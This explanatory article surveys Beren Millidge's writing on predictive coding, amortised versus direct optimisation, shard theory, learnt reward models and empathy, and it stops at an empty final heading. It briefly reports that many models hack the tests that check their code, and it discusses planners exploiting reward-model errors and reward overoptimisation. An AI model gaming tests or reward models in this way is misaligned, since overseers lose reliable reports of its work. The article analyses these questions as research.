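# Beren Millidge on the brain, reward and AI alignment, 2022–2023

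## Predictive coding, backpropagation and Millidge's move to alignment

Beren Millidge is a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience. Between late 2022 and mid-2023, Millidge wrote a series of posts about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people want. The posts appeared on a personal blog and on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the risks of advanced AI. In them, Millidge bases arguments about alignment on the brain, the one general learning system that already has values, with basic rewards set by evolution.

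Millidge did a PhD at the University of Edinburgh from 2017 to 2021, then worked at Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher with Rafal Bogacz, who studies how networks of neurons learn. From September 2022 to May 2023, Millidge was head of research at Conjecture, a London alignment company. After two months as a co-founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Millidge moved to Zyphra, a company that builds language models, and is now its chief scientist.

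### Prediction, reward and the language-model parallel

Millidge's alignment posts build on a simple division of labour between two parts of the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, learns by predicting what the senses will deliver next. It doesn't need to be given correct answers, because the next sight or sound shows whether the prediction was right. Over time this produces a world model, an internal representation of how things work that is good enough to predict from. The basal ganglia, a cluster of deeper structures that help to select actions, learn from reward instead, with the chemical dopamine carrying much of their training signal.

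Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this second kind of learning. An agent finds itself in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the mapping it has learnt from situations to actions. Its value function gives the total future reward to expect from a state under a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. One common way to learn the value function V is to compare successive estimates. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward r, the error is

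δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, a number a little below one, discounts the future. A positive δ means that things went better than expected, so the estimate for s should rise and the action just taken should become more likely. On the standard account, dopamine neurons signal something close to δ. Once an animal has learnt that a tone precedes juice, these neurons fire at the tone, stay near their usual rate when the juice arrives, and fall quiet if it fails to come. The juice is a primary reward, one whose worth to the animal evolution has fixed.

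Developers train a large language model in two similar stages. They first pretrain it on a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They then train it further by reinforcement, scoring its answers and adjusting it towards the ones that score well. Pretraining corresponds to the cortex, and reinforcement to the basal ganglia. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) also compares pretraining to the cortex, with the reservation that biologically plausible networks hold the past in recurrent loops, while a language model has a long stretch of the past text directly available. The two kinds of learning also run side by side throughout an animal's life, whereas in a language model one mostly follows the other.

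### How a predictive coding network learns

The idea that the cortex learns by prediction doesn't explain how a wrong prediction changes the right connections. Working out which of a network's connections, or weights, caused an error is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. The network computes its output in a forward pass, and the training program measures the error in that output. The program then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

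Few neuroscientists think the brain implements backpropagation directly. The correction to a weight deep in the network depends on everything between it and the output, but a synapse has access to little beyond the two neurons it joins. The backward signal also has to pass through exact copies of the forward weights, which is known as the weight transport problem.

Predictive coding offers another route. In the usual picture of perception, higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower ones, and only the errors travel up. For training on labelled examples, researchers turn the direction round, so that predictions run from the input towards the output. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, set out the algorithm in this form. Layer l has an activity x_l and receives from the layer before it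 a prediction f(W_l x_{l−1}), where W_l holds the weights and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The prediction error is the difference, ε_l = x_l − f(W_l x_{l−1}). The energy of the network is the sum of the squared errors, here with a factor of one half to tidy the derivatives:

F = ½ Σ ε_l².

To train on one example, the experimenter fixes the first layer to the input and the last to the correct answer. In the inference phase, the weights stay fixed while the activities of the layers in between change by gradient descent on the energy. This pulls each layer towards the value predicted for it and towards a value that would better predict the next layer. When the two pulls balance, the weights take one gradient descent step on the same energy. The change to a weight is the error at its output end times the activity at its input end (and the slope of f), so the update uses only local information.

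The smallest possible example shows what this does and how it departs from backpropagation. Take a chain of three units with no nonlinearity, an input of 1, a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 2. The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 2. Suppose the target is 4. With the output fixed at 4, the energy depends only on the hidden activity x:

F = ½(x − 1)² + ½(4 − 2x)².

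Its slope is zero where x − 1 = 2(4 − 2x), which gives x = 1.8. The hidden error is then 0.8 and the output error 0.4. The input predicts a hidden activity of 1, and a hidden activity of 2 would produce the target exactly, so the network settles between the two, much closer to 2. Millidge and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks.

Backpropagation leaves the hidden activity at 1. The output error is 2, and multiplying by the second weight gives a hidden error of 4.

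Suppose predictive coding runs again, but with both predictions held at their forward-pass values, 1 and 2, while the activities settle. The output error then stays at 2 whatever the hidden activity is. The hidden activity rises until its own error balances 2 × 2, which happens at an activity of 5. The hidden and output errors are 4 and 2, exactly as in backpropagation. The weight changes also match if the second weight's update uses the old hidden activity of 1. But the output prediction is still held at 2, although a hidden activity of 5 would normally predict 10.

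| Method | Hidden activity | Hidden error | Output error | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive coding | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Backpropagation | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Predictive coding, predictions frozen | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The changes are in units of the learning rate. A larger learning rate would not turn the first row into the second, because the proportions differ.

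### The match with backpropagation

Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation in simple layered networks. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the result to any computation made of differentiable steps, even if it branches. They attached an error unit to every intermediate quantity and worked backwards from the output. At equilibrium, each quantity's error equals the sum of the errors of the quantities it feeds into, each multiplied by the derivative linking the two. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute gradients in the same way, so if the two procedures agree at the output, they agree at every earlier step.

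They agree if the derivatives take their forward-pass values. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) state this condition explicitly in their review, *Predictive Coding*, as the fixed prediction assumption. This assumption is the freezing step in the chain above.

The 2020 experiments covered three kinds of network. A small convolutional network classified images from the standard SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, a recurrent network predicted the national origin of names from their spelling, and an LSTM, a more complex recurrent network, predicted the next character in the works of Shakespeare. Millidge and two colleagues found that each performed almost identically to the same network trained with backpropagation. But each settling step in the inference phase takes about as much computation as a whole backward pass, and the convolutional network needed about 100 steps per update and the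 LSTM about 200. The researchers conceded that even 50 steps would be too slow for a brain that has to react to the world, though they hoped that slowly changing input would keep it near equilibrium.

The result attracted attention outside neuroscience. On LessWrong, lsusr wrote that the paper "permanently fuses artificial intelligence and neuroscience". The blog Astral Codex Ten was more restrained in *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*, noting that the two fields remain very different in practice but counting the work as some evidence that natural and artificial intelligence are more alike than people had thought. Some LessWrong readers argued instead that the brain probably does something else, since doing backpropagation this way takes a hundred times as much computation. Millidge was also cautious, pointing out in a comment at the time that predictive coding has a weight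 transport problem of its own and needs an implausibly neat pairing of prediction neurons with error neurons.

Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, raised a more damaging objection to the frozen predictions: the standard derivation of predictive coding, as a form of statistical inference, does not yield the fixed prediction assumption. Worse, any neural machinery able to run the frozen version could run backpropagation directly. If so, the frozen version is no more plausible than backpropagation itself.

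Millidge's own later theory points the same way. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, traced several such results to one fact. They covered two earlier routes from predictive coding to backpropagation and two older algorithms, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning. In all of them the energy splits into an internal part I and the loss at the output L, with a number λ that sets how strongly the loss counts:

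E = I + λL.

When the network settles with no target, the internal part of its energy has zero slope. When the target is then introduced, the only force at that instant is −λ times the gradient of the loss, which is the gradient backpropagation computes. An algorithm that uses this first movement directly gets the exact gradient, but it needs a way to time each layer's update to the signal's arrival. Alternatively, it can let the network settle again close to where it began, which gives an approximation whose error grows with the distance moved.

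The chain shows the second option. When the output's squared error has a weight of 0.01, the hidden activity settles at about 1.04. Scaled back up, the errors are 3.85 and 1.92, close to 4 and 2. Millidge and colleagues used the same value of λ to train a four-layer network on handwritten digits, and its updates stayed almost perfectly aligned with backpropagation's. So predictive coding becomes backpropagation to the extent that its inference phase does nothing, but that phase made it a distinct theory of learning.

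### The reassessment of March 2023

Six months after joining Conjecture, Millidge published a frank criticism of this literature, including Millidge's own papers, and called the equivalence between predictive coding and backpropagation "largely a dead end" as an explanation of the brain. Millidge argued that approximating backpropagation well enough requires assumptions that bring back its biological implausibilities, and that the result is a bad version of backpropagation. Researchers had spent years on a relationship that a few lines of mathematics can express, and they still did not know how the cortex assigns credit.

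Millidge did not give up on predictive coding, but suggested studying it where it differs from backpropagation, in learning from few examples or from a continuous stream, and in networks with unusual wiring. Millidge expected it to be less efficient than backpropagation on ordinary graphics chips, because a digital machine has to simulate the network's settling step by step. Analogue hardware might settle through its own physics, with almost no extra computation.

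Millidge left the field for a different reason. He had once thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would need insights from neuroscience. By 2023, scaling, simple objectives and backpropagation looked sufficient to him, and he expected at least another hundredfold of scaling. He therefore came to see alignment as the urgent problem and the brain's learning rule as a side issue.

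Research from 2026 addresses each of these points, and its findings on the "dead end" are more favorable to predictive coding than Millidge's were. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) studies the ordinary algorithm, with nothing frozen. For linear networks with a single output, the energy after settling equals the usual loss divided by a factor that depends on the weights. In the chain, the loss is 2, the settled energy is 0.4 and the factor is 5. In networks much wider than they are deep, with suitably scaled weights, the factor approaches 1, and predictive coding and backpropagation compute the same gradients. The proof covers only linear networks, but experiments with convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models, showed the same convergence.

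Innocenti suggests in *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?* that the cortex may be in this regime, since it has six layers and roughly ten thousand synapses per neuron. A visual signal crosses several patches of cortex, each with its own six layers, but the brain is still far wider than it is deep. This weakens Millidge's objection that the equivalence always depends on artificial assumptions. It does not solve the weight transport problem, because the settling equations still send errors back through the forward weights.

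*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) also supports Millidge's hope that predictive coding can learn from few examples. The paper measures how directly an update moves a network's output towards the target. Its toy network has two outputs, one wrong and one already right. By calculation, backpropagation's first step shifts the correct output half as far as the wrong one, while predictive coding's shifts it only 0.4 times as far. Less interference with the correct output means fewer wasted examples. The advantage is largest in deep, narrow and already-trained networks. It persisted over whole training runs, although the main runs used linear networks with 20 units per layer.

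Together, these two results make it harder to argue that predictive coding explains why people learn from so little data. Its advantage over backpropagation is greatest in narrow networks, and the two algorithms become nearly equivalent in very wide ones. If the cortex is as wide as Innocenti suggests, it may well use predictive coding to approximate backpropagation, but then predictive coding should not learn much faster than backpropagation.

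Millidge's pessimism about scaling predictive coding has held up. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, report that performance falls once predictive coding networks grow beyond about seven layers, because the error fades before it reaches the early layers. They join a short stack of layers into a loop and let the signal circulate, so the network can settle for longer instead of having more layers. One such network solved 99.3 per cent of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. Another learnt to model text from TinyStories and WikiText-103, the largest language datasets anyone had tried with predictive coding, though both are tiny compared with what commercial models train on. Innocenti still names the computation needed for inference as the main bottleneck and thinks that beating backpropagation will take analogue hardware. This is close to what Millidge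 wrote three years earlier, and nothing in this work suggests that reaching AGI requires neuroscience.

### What the alignment posts need

The alignment posts depend on very little of this. They need the claim that the cortex builds its world model by prediction. Millidge kept that claim in March 2023 while discarding the equivalence, and he credited predictive coding theorists with anticipating how language models now learn. There is direct evidence for the claim. According to *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, researchers have found neurons in visual and auditory cortex that encode predictions or prediction errors. In areas that respond to faces, a strong early response at a higher level precedes a drop in activity lower down, as one would expect if a prediction had cancelled the signal.

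Millidge thought such recordings were supportive but not conclusive, because many different circuits can carry out the same computation, and one can rewrite linear predictive coding without explicit error neurons. For the same reason, a failure to find error neurons would count against one wiring diagram but not against the broader claim.

The posts' arguments concern what a system comes to represent when it learns by prediction, and what reward then does with those representations. The learning rule, whether backpropagation, ordinary predictive coding or one not yet described, matters to these arguments only if it changes what the system ends up representing, which it might. Millidge and colleagues proved that predictive coding, under certain conditions, converges to points where the backpropagation loss is also flat, but they noted that these need not be the same points that backpropagation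 would find.

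## How reward shapes an agent: planners, learnt habits and shards

An agent with a good world model still has to choose what to do, and reward can influence that choice in two ways. The agent may compare possible actions when it acts and take the one it expects to bring the most reward. Or reward may have shaped the agent's habits during training, and the agent now follows them without referring to reward. In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), Millidge called the first case direct optimization and the second amortized optimization, using terms from Bayesian statistics. Most of his later alignment posts depend on this distinction.

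### Direct and amortised optimisation

Direct optimisation means working out the best action afresh in each situation. Write x for the situation, A for the set of available actions and L(x, y) for the loss that follows from action y. A direct optimiser returns the action with the lowest loss:

y* = argmin_{y ∈ A} L(x, y).

Amortised optimisation starts from a dataset D of situations paired with good solutions. Training looks for the parameters φ that let a function f reproduce those solutions as closely as possible on average:

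φ* = argmin_φ E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ℓ(y, f_φ(x))],

where ℓ measures the mismatch. From then on the answer in any situation is simply f_φ*(x), with no search. Training is expensive, but each later use is cheap, so the cost spreads out over them. Millidge wrote the formulas for Bayesian inference, where the thing to choose is a probability distribution. The more general form given here follows a reader's restatement under the LessWrong version of the post.

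In chess, x is the position and y is a move. A tree-search program needs only the rules and a lot of computing time. It generates the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome. A trained network needs millions of recorded games for training, but can then produce a move in a single pass.

With unlimited computing power, the tree search would play perfect chess, while the network would become a perfect model of its data. If the players in the dataset usually made mistakes in some type of endgame, the network would make them just as often. Millidge argued that, for the same reason, asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves alignment cannot work even in theory. The internet of 2022 contains no such book, and a better predictor would only get closer to what people in 2022 would have guessed it said. One LessWrong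 reader pointed out that an agent that learns by reinforcement makes its own data, so it could use extra computing power to generate experience until the dataset contained everything a search would have found.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines search with learnt networks. One network picks out promising moves for the search to start from, and a learnt value function estimates who is winning, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. In later programs of this type, the search results also train the networks, which improves later searches. People also seem to combine planning with habit. They act on habit in familiar situations or when distracted, and can plan when a problem is new and they have the energy.

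Millidge argued that with a sufficiently powerful planner, designers control only the reward function, so safety rests entirely on it. More search can take such a planner arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had this kind of agent in mind. An amortised agent, by contrast, can go only as far as its network generalises, so designers can also shape it through its training data, and its behaviour should stay close to what it learnt. Millidge expected extra computing power to make such an agent safer, provided dangerous actions were rare in the data.

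Readers raised two strong objections. One reader replied that any task can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so the reassurance comes from the limits of current networks and not from amortisation itself. Another asked why scaling laws measured on familiar data should predict errors on unfamiliar data, when nobody can list all the unfamiliar cases. Millidge was uncertain which design would win, but thought a mostly amortised hybrid was the most likely.

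### Shards as circuits

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes what amortised learning would produce. On their account, human values are influences on decision-making, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. With repetition the person acquires a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are involved and has little effect otherwise.

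Pope and Turner intend the theory to cover AI systems too. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced it as a perspective that emphasises what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The theory implies that an agent trained on reward need not want reward. In a discussion of whether capabilities will generalise more than alignment, Turner gave the example of people, who probably value positive feedback but do not generally organise their lives around maximising it.

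Millidge at first found this confusing, but amortisation explained it. A policy repeats and generalises what earned reward before, and all the maximising takes place in training. He was less sure why behaviour should split into shards at all. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023), he guesses that shards are loosely coupled circuits within the network that each implement a behaviour that has earned reward. A new situation activates each circuit according to how closely the situation resembles those in which the circuit's behaviour earned reward. The circuits then compete through a function such as softmax, which turns a set of scores into shares that add up to one.

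Each reward could instead slightly adjust the whole network, so that no part is dedicated to any one behaviour. Millidge called this the "one big circuit" view. Alternatively, interpretations of the scene might compete, with a shared system translating the winning one into movement.

The interpretability evidence that Millidge cited was mixed on whether networks form separate circuits. Inception V1, an image classifier, builds fur detectors out of curve detectors and dog detectors out of fur detectors, and each feature draws on many features in the layer below, so the network looks like one big circuit. In transformers, researchers had isolated more self-contained circuits, including one for continuing repeated sequences and another for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. But a circuit that identifies indirect objects is very different from a value. Inception V1 also learnt from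 labelled images and the transformers from text, while shard theory is about agents trained by reward. Millidge knew of almost no work on the internals of large networks trained this way.

In a footnote, Millidge joked that shard theorists were reinventing behaviourism, "except this time programming agents for which it is true". A commenter objected that behaviourism is wrong and that shard theory differs from it in important ways. Another defended some behaviourists, citing the animal-training book *Don't Shoot the Dog*, which takes into account what the animal has worked out about its training. The objection to Millidge's comparison is reasonable because, in Pope and Turner's example, reward strengthens thoughts as well as movements. A third commenter understood some shards as bidding for control of a small planning module, which then finds the action that suits them best; this would make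 them more than cached responses. A 2024 critique of shard theory as an account of humans accepts that the theory resembles conditioning, but argues that it neglects top-down influences, which could make learnt values depend less on the context that produced them.

Millidge moved in a similar direction, and in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) he treated the shards that matter for values as habits of thought rather than behaviour. On this account, the prefrontal cortex learns by reinforcement how to steer the world model, including how to judge whether an action is good. These habits can outlast the beliefs behind them, so a person who has given up an ideology may still judge people by its categories.

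### Planning inside a learnt network

Habits of thought can include planning, which makes direct and amortised optimisation hard to distinguish. A mesa-optimiser is a learnt model that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. In Millidge's terms, the question is whether amortised training will produce a direct optimiser within the network. Millidge thought this would be difficult in a single forward pass, because a fixed number of layers leaves little room for the branching and iteration that search needs. The LessWrong version added that a language model could search across many passes, since each token it writes is fed back as input. Some readers thought Millidge was too confident about single passes, given how little anyone knows about what search requires of an architecture.

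There is now evidence of planning by both routes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line leading up to that word. So a network with no built-in search can choose a target and work towards it. The experiment doesn't show the network scoring many options against an objective, so it doesn't demonstrate a mesa-optimiser.

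Reasoning models give stronger evidence for planning across passes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and its answers grew longer as it learnt to check its steps and try other approaches. By Millidge's definitions this training was amortised, but it gave the model a habit of deliberating.

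Results like these also narrow the claim about the textbook from 2100. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. AI systems have since settled far more famous open problems, with solutions that no training text contained. These results don't strictly refute Millidge's claim, because it was about models trained only to predict text, without a reward or an external check. But the claim turned out to be of little use for predicting what AI could achieve. His argument that an amortised system would be safer is weaker too, because it relied on the same premise, that such a system stays near its data.

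### Why the reward function has to be learnt

An agent needs a source of reward whether it plans or acts on habit. In *AGI will have learnt reward models*, which appeared on LessWrong as *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, Millidge argues that for any complex goal this source must be a learnt function. He criticises the idea of a "wrapper mind", an agent whose planner maximises a fixed utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world). The design assumes that this function can score any future the planner imagines.

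Suppose that designers write a utility function by hand for an AI that maximises paperclips. If the function takes the AI's observations as its input, which is the obvious choice, only visible paperclips count. The AI would lose utility whenever it looked away, even to make more, so it would do best to stare at the ones it had. The designers would also need to know in advance what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the AI's sensors, and a new camera would break the function.

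The other candidate is the AI's internal estimate of the state of the world, which can include paperclips that are out of sight. To use it, the designers would have to know how a future superintelligence represents paperclips. If the AI later learnt better physics and reorganised its concepts, the function's input variables would no longer mean the same thing. Millidge concluded that designers will have to fit a function u_θ(x) to examples of states and their values, though he conceded that his argument doesn't prove a hand-written function impossible. Designers can correct the fitted function later with more examples. It will also give value to states that resemble rewarded ones, a property Millidge later used to explain empathy.

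Chess and Go avoid the problem because the rules define both the states and what counts as winning. Mathematics has turned out to be similar. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules rather than a learnt reward model, partly because models tend to exploit learnt rewards during large-scale training. A system can therefore become very capable at tasks with checkable answers before the problem arises, but most of what people want from an AI can't be checked in this way.

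Defenders of the wrapper mind often appeal to coherence theorems, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money without limit. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, then start again. Millidge replied that full consistency and finding the exploits both take too much computation in a complex world, and that an agent can stop trading with someone who keeps winning.

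In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge argued that efficiency also ties an agent's goals to its abilities. A planner with a separate reward function can switch to a new one immediately, but a policy trained on one reward may be useless for another, and its network may never have learnt the facts the new reward requires. Systems that keep every goal available must spend resources on information they rarely use, so Millidge expected practical designs to give up some flexibility. Commenters pointed out that the orthogonality thesis claims only that high intelligence and any given goal can in principle go together, and Millidge agreed to look for a better name. One commenter added that, by the same argument, training on conversation may make friendliness easy to instil, but training on long strategic games would make power-seeking easy to instil. Language models do retain some flexibility.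 Zershaaneh Qureshi describes Owain Evans's work on persona vectors, which are internal representations of traits such as sycophancy that researchers can strengthen or weaken.

### Whether values generalise as far as abilities

Millidge inferred from the argument above that if an AI's abilities carry over to new situations, its values probably will too, contrary to a common fear. If the reward model is a neural network trained much like the rest of the system, it should generalise about as well.

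Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. A small addition to a large network is often enough to make a working reward model. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know when things are not going as they want well before they can do much about it. A system that is unsure how good a situation is can also assume the worst, but a system that is unsure how to act has no such safe default.

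These are good reasons to expect an AI to understand human values, but it might still not act on them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour generalise more than it helps behaviour that accords with human values. An accurate reward model protects people only if it governs what the agent does, and Millidge admitted to not fully understanding how values get into the habitual part of an agent.

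OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether training a model on documents about AI behaviour before reinforcement learning affects how it behaves afterwards. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the first version scored best and the second worst. On most of the broader chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored alike, and on tests where the model acts as an agent, average scores for all three were about the same. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did.

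That is evidence against relying on training data to shape an amortised agent, though it comes from a modest amount of one kind of fiction. It is weaker evidence about whether good judgement generalises, because the tests measured conduct. Conduct improved on all but one of the chat tests during reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, which fits Millidge's optimism better than the reading result does.

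Millidge also took encouragement from evolution, which selected for descendants and produced people who mostly care about their children and often want more of them. It did so even though it could act only through the genome, by blind variation, with a few bits of feedback per generation and no control over what a child experiences. AI developers, by contrast, choose the architecture and the data, and can test and inspect the result.

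The comparison with evolution proves less than Millidge hoped. Evolution could fail countless times, while the developers of a very powerful system may need to avoid even one failure. Control over data helps only if developers know what a given dataset will produce, and Millidge acknowledged in a footnote that a theory of this might be as hard as alignment itself. Pope distrusts analogies with evolution for another reason, which *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* explains. He argues that evolution wipes most of what each generation learns, whereas AI training is more like one continuous lifetime. Pope used this argument against pessimists, but it also weakens any reassurance drawn from the analogy.

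### The planner as adversary

Millidge described the danger that a planner will exploit errors in a learnt reward model. The planner looks for whatever the model scores highest. In unfamiliar situations, some of the highest scores will be mistakes, and finding one is often easier than solving the actual problem. Even if the reward function is perfect, a planner can exploit errors in a learnt world model in the same way, by finding a path to the reward that exists only in the model.

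Millidge thought that this would limit the harm, because plans fitted to noise in the reward model would produce incoherent actions rather than the pursuit of some alien goal. He thought the accuracy of an agent's reward model would therefore always cap how powerfully it could optimise. A LessWrong reader replied that an agent can coherently pursue any utility function, even a broken one. For instance, if the function came to depend only on sensor readings, the agent could competently secure those readings for as long as it existed.

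The reply is right about the errors that matter most. A systematic error, such as rewarding the appearance of success, amounts to a different goal, though random errors may well produce erratic behaviour. OpenAI's tests included programming problems with no honest solution. On these, many models tend to hack the tests that check their code, which is not incoherent behaviour.

Measurements of reward models tell a similar story. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised against the imitations, either by generating many answers and keeping the best-scoring one, which is direct optimisation, or by reinforcement learning, which is amortised. If d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the system has moved from its starting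 point (the KL divergence), the true reward followed

d(α − βd) for picking the best answer, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with different constants α and β for each method. In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps improving. The decline is smooth, with no sign of a point where behaviour falls apart and the danger ends.

Millidge regarded this sort of failure as overfitting, and argued in a comment that regularisation could in theory control it, especially if the AI had an estimate of its reward model's uncertainty. Such an agent would stay close to familiar behaviour wherever its estimates were poor. This works only if the reward model is uncertain where it is wrong, and a planner will search out the places where the model is confidently wrong.

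By March 2024, Millidge thought most of the danger lay in hybrids of search and learnt heuristics. Commenting on Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Millidge predicted that AI would develop towards systems like AlphaGo, in which the two improve each other, and thought these more dangerous than scaled-up generative models. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier hope that a planner would defeat itself. Turner replied that direct optimisation had not worked at scale, and that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was extremely good even without its search. Reasoning models have since shown that each was partly right, since deliberation does work at scale, but mostly as something the network has learnt to do, without a separate planner.

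## What the brain's reward system suggests: empathy and adjustable goals

A learnt reward model must score states that the agent has never experienced, and it will score some of them wrongly. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argued that an agent with purely selfish rewards can come to care about others because its reward model mistakenly scores their experiences much like the agent's own. Millidge thought this mistake might be good for people. Hunger and thirst change what an animal wants without any retraining, so Millidge also suggested that engineers might be able to build learners with adjustable goals, as evolution did.

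### Empathy as a by-product

The brain's reward model takes the cortex's codes as input, and a good world model gives similar events nearby codes in its latent space. Burning your hand and watching a friend burn theirs have a lot in common, so their codes overlap. If the reward model is smooth, the bad score it learnt from your burn carries over to your friend's.

Millidge explained mirror neurons in the same way. These neurons fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it, as one would expect of neurons that represent the action itself. To avoid the overlap, a brain would have to store every concept twice, once for itself and once for others. Millidge accepted that evolution has since strengthened empathy in some settings, such as parenting, and weakened it in others, but held that the basic capacity arises without being specifically selected for.

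On this theory, empathy should come in degrees and be strongest towards those most like oneself. People do empathise more with their own group, and with species more closely related to ours. Nearly all mammals should show some empathy, since they share the same basic brain architecture. Millidge cited experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat receive electric shocks, and would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. Elephants and dolphins nurse injured companions, including unrelated ones.

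These findings fit the theory, but they also fit its main rival, which holds that empathy evolved because helping relatives and allies is advantageous. If so, empathy should also be stronger towards those close to oneself and common among social mammals.

Millidge also cited a study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents that used magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity through the magnetic fields it produces. Both groups showed an initial burst of empathy towards people on either side. The response to the other side then faded, while the response to their own side grew. Millidge inferred that people learn the suppression, since evolution cannot encode in advance who the enemy will be. The timing suggests that empathy comes first and group loyalty modifies it, but it doesn't show whether the initial burst is a by-product or an adaptation.

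### What happens when the reward model keeps learning

A toy model shows where the theory is weak. Suppose that the world model describes each event with two features, each equal to 1 or 0. "Pain" records whether someone is in pain, and "self" records whether the event is happening to the agent. The reward model is a weighted sum:

R = a · pain + b · self.

The primary reward is −1 when the agent is in pain and 0 otherwise. At first the agent learns only from its own experience, so "self" is always 1. It learns from painless moments that b is 0, and from painful ones that a is −1. When someone else is hurt, "pain" is 1 and "self" is 0, so the model gives −1, the same score as for the agent's own pain, which is the effect Millidge described.

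Now the agent watches other people get hurt. The model predicts −1 each time, but the agent feels nothing, so the actual reward is 0. The error pushes a back towards 0. With only two weights, the model can't exactly fit the agent's own pain, other people's pain and the agent's own painless moments. If all three are equally common, the best fit is a = b = −1/3. Other people's pain then scores −1/3, so some empathy remains, but the agent's own pain scores only −2/3 instead of −1, and its painless moments score −1/3 instead of 0.

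Adding a third feature that equals 1 only when "pain" and "self" are both 1 removes all these errors. The model gives this combined feature a weight of −1 and the other two a weight of 0, so the agent's own pain scores −1 again and other people's pain scores 0.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also works from neuroscience, made this objection in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look similar, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. A child who has only eaten tofu might expect to like feta, but will find out at the first bite whether they do. Similarly, eating tofu fills you up, while watching your friend Ahmed eat it doesn't. A world model also has to distinguish the two, if only because you need to chew when you eat and not when you watch. Byrnes allowed that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but he expected learning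 to correct this quickly.

The objection still holds despite Millidge's point about storage, because the brain can tell its own pain from other people's without duplicating every concept. It can keep one concept of pain and combine it with "self" wherever the difference affects reward.

Some spillover could still last. When a reader mentioned flinching at the sight of someone being punched, Byrnes replied that such false alarms do almost no harm. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2 per cent chance of preceding a blow to the stomach, it is worth tensing up every time, so the brain should learn only weakly from the 98 per cent of cases in which no blow comes. This might preserve neural resonance, the visceral sense of another's pain, which Millidge attributed to a separate circuit centred on the amygdala. It is much less likely to preserve a willingness to make sacrifices for other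 people, because those mistakes do more harm to the person making them.

Another reader suggested that in a very social species, other people's welfare does predict one's own. The correct score for their pain would then be negative, and learning would not erase it. Byrnes answered that people drop plenty of childhood habits once their circumstances change, and that someone who was kind for personal advantage would likewise stop being kind once it no longer benefited them.

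### A mechanism that could make empathy last

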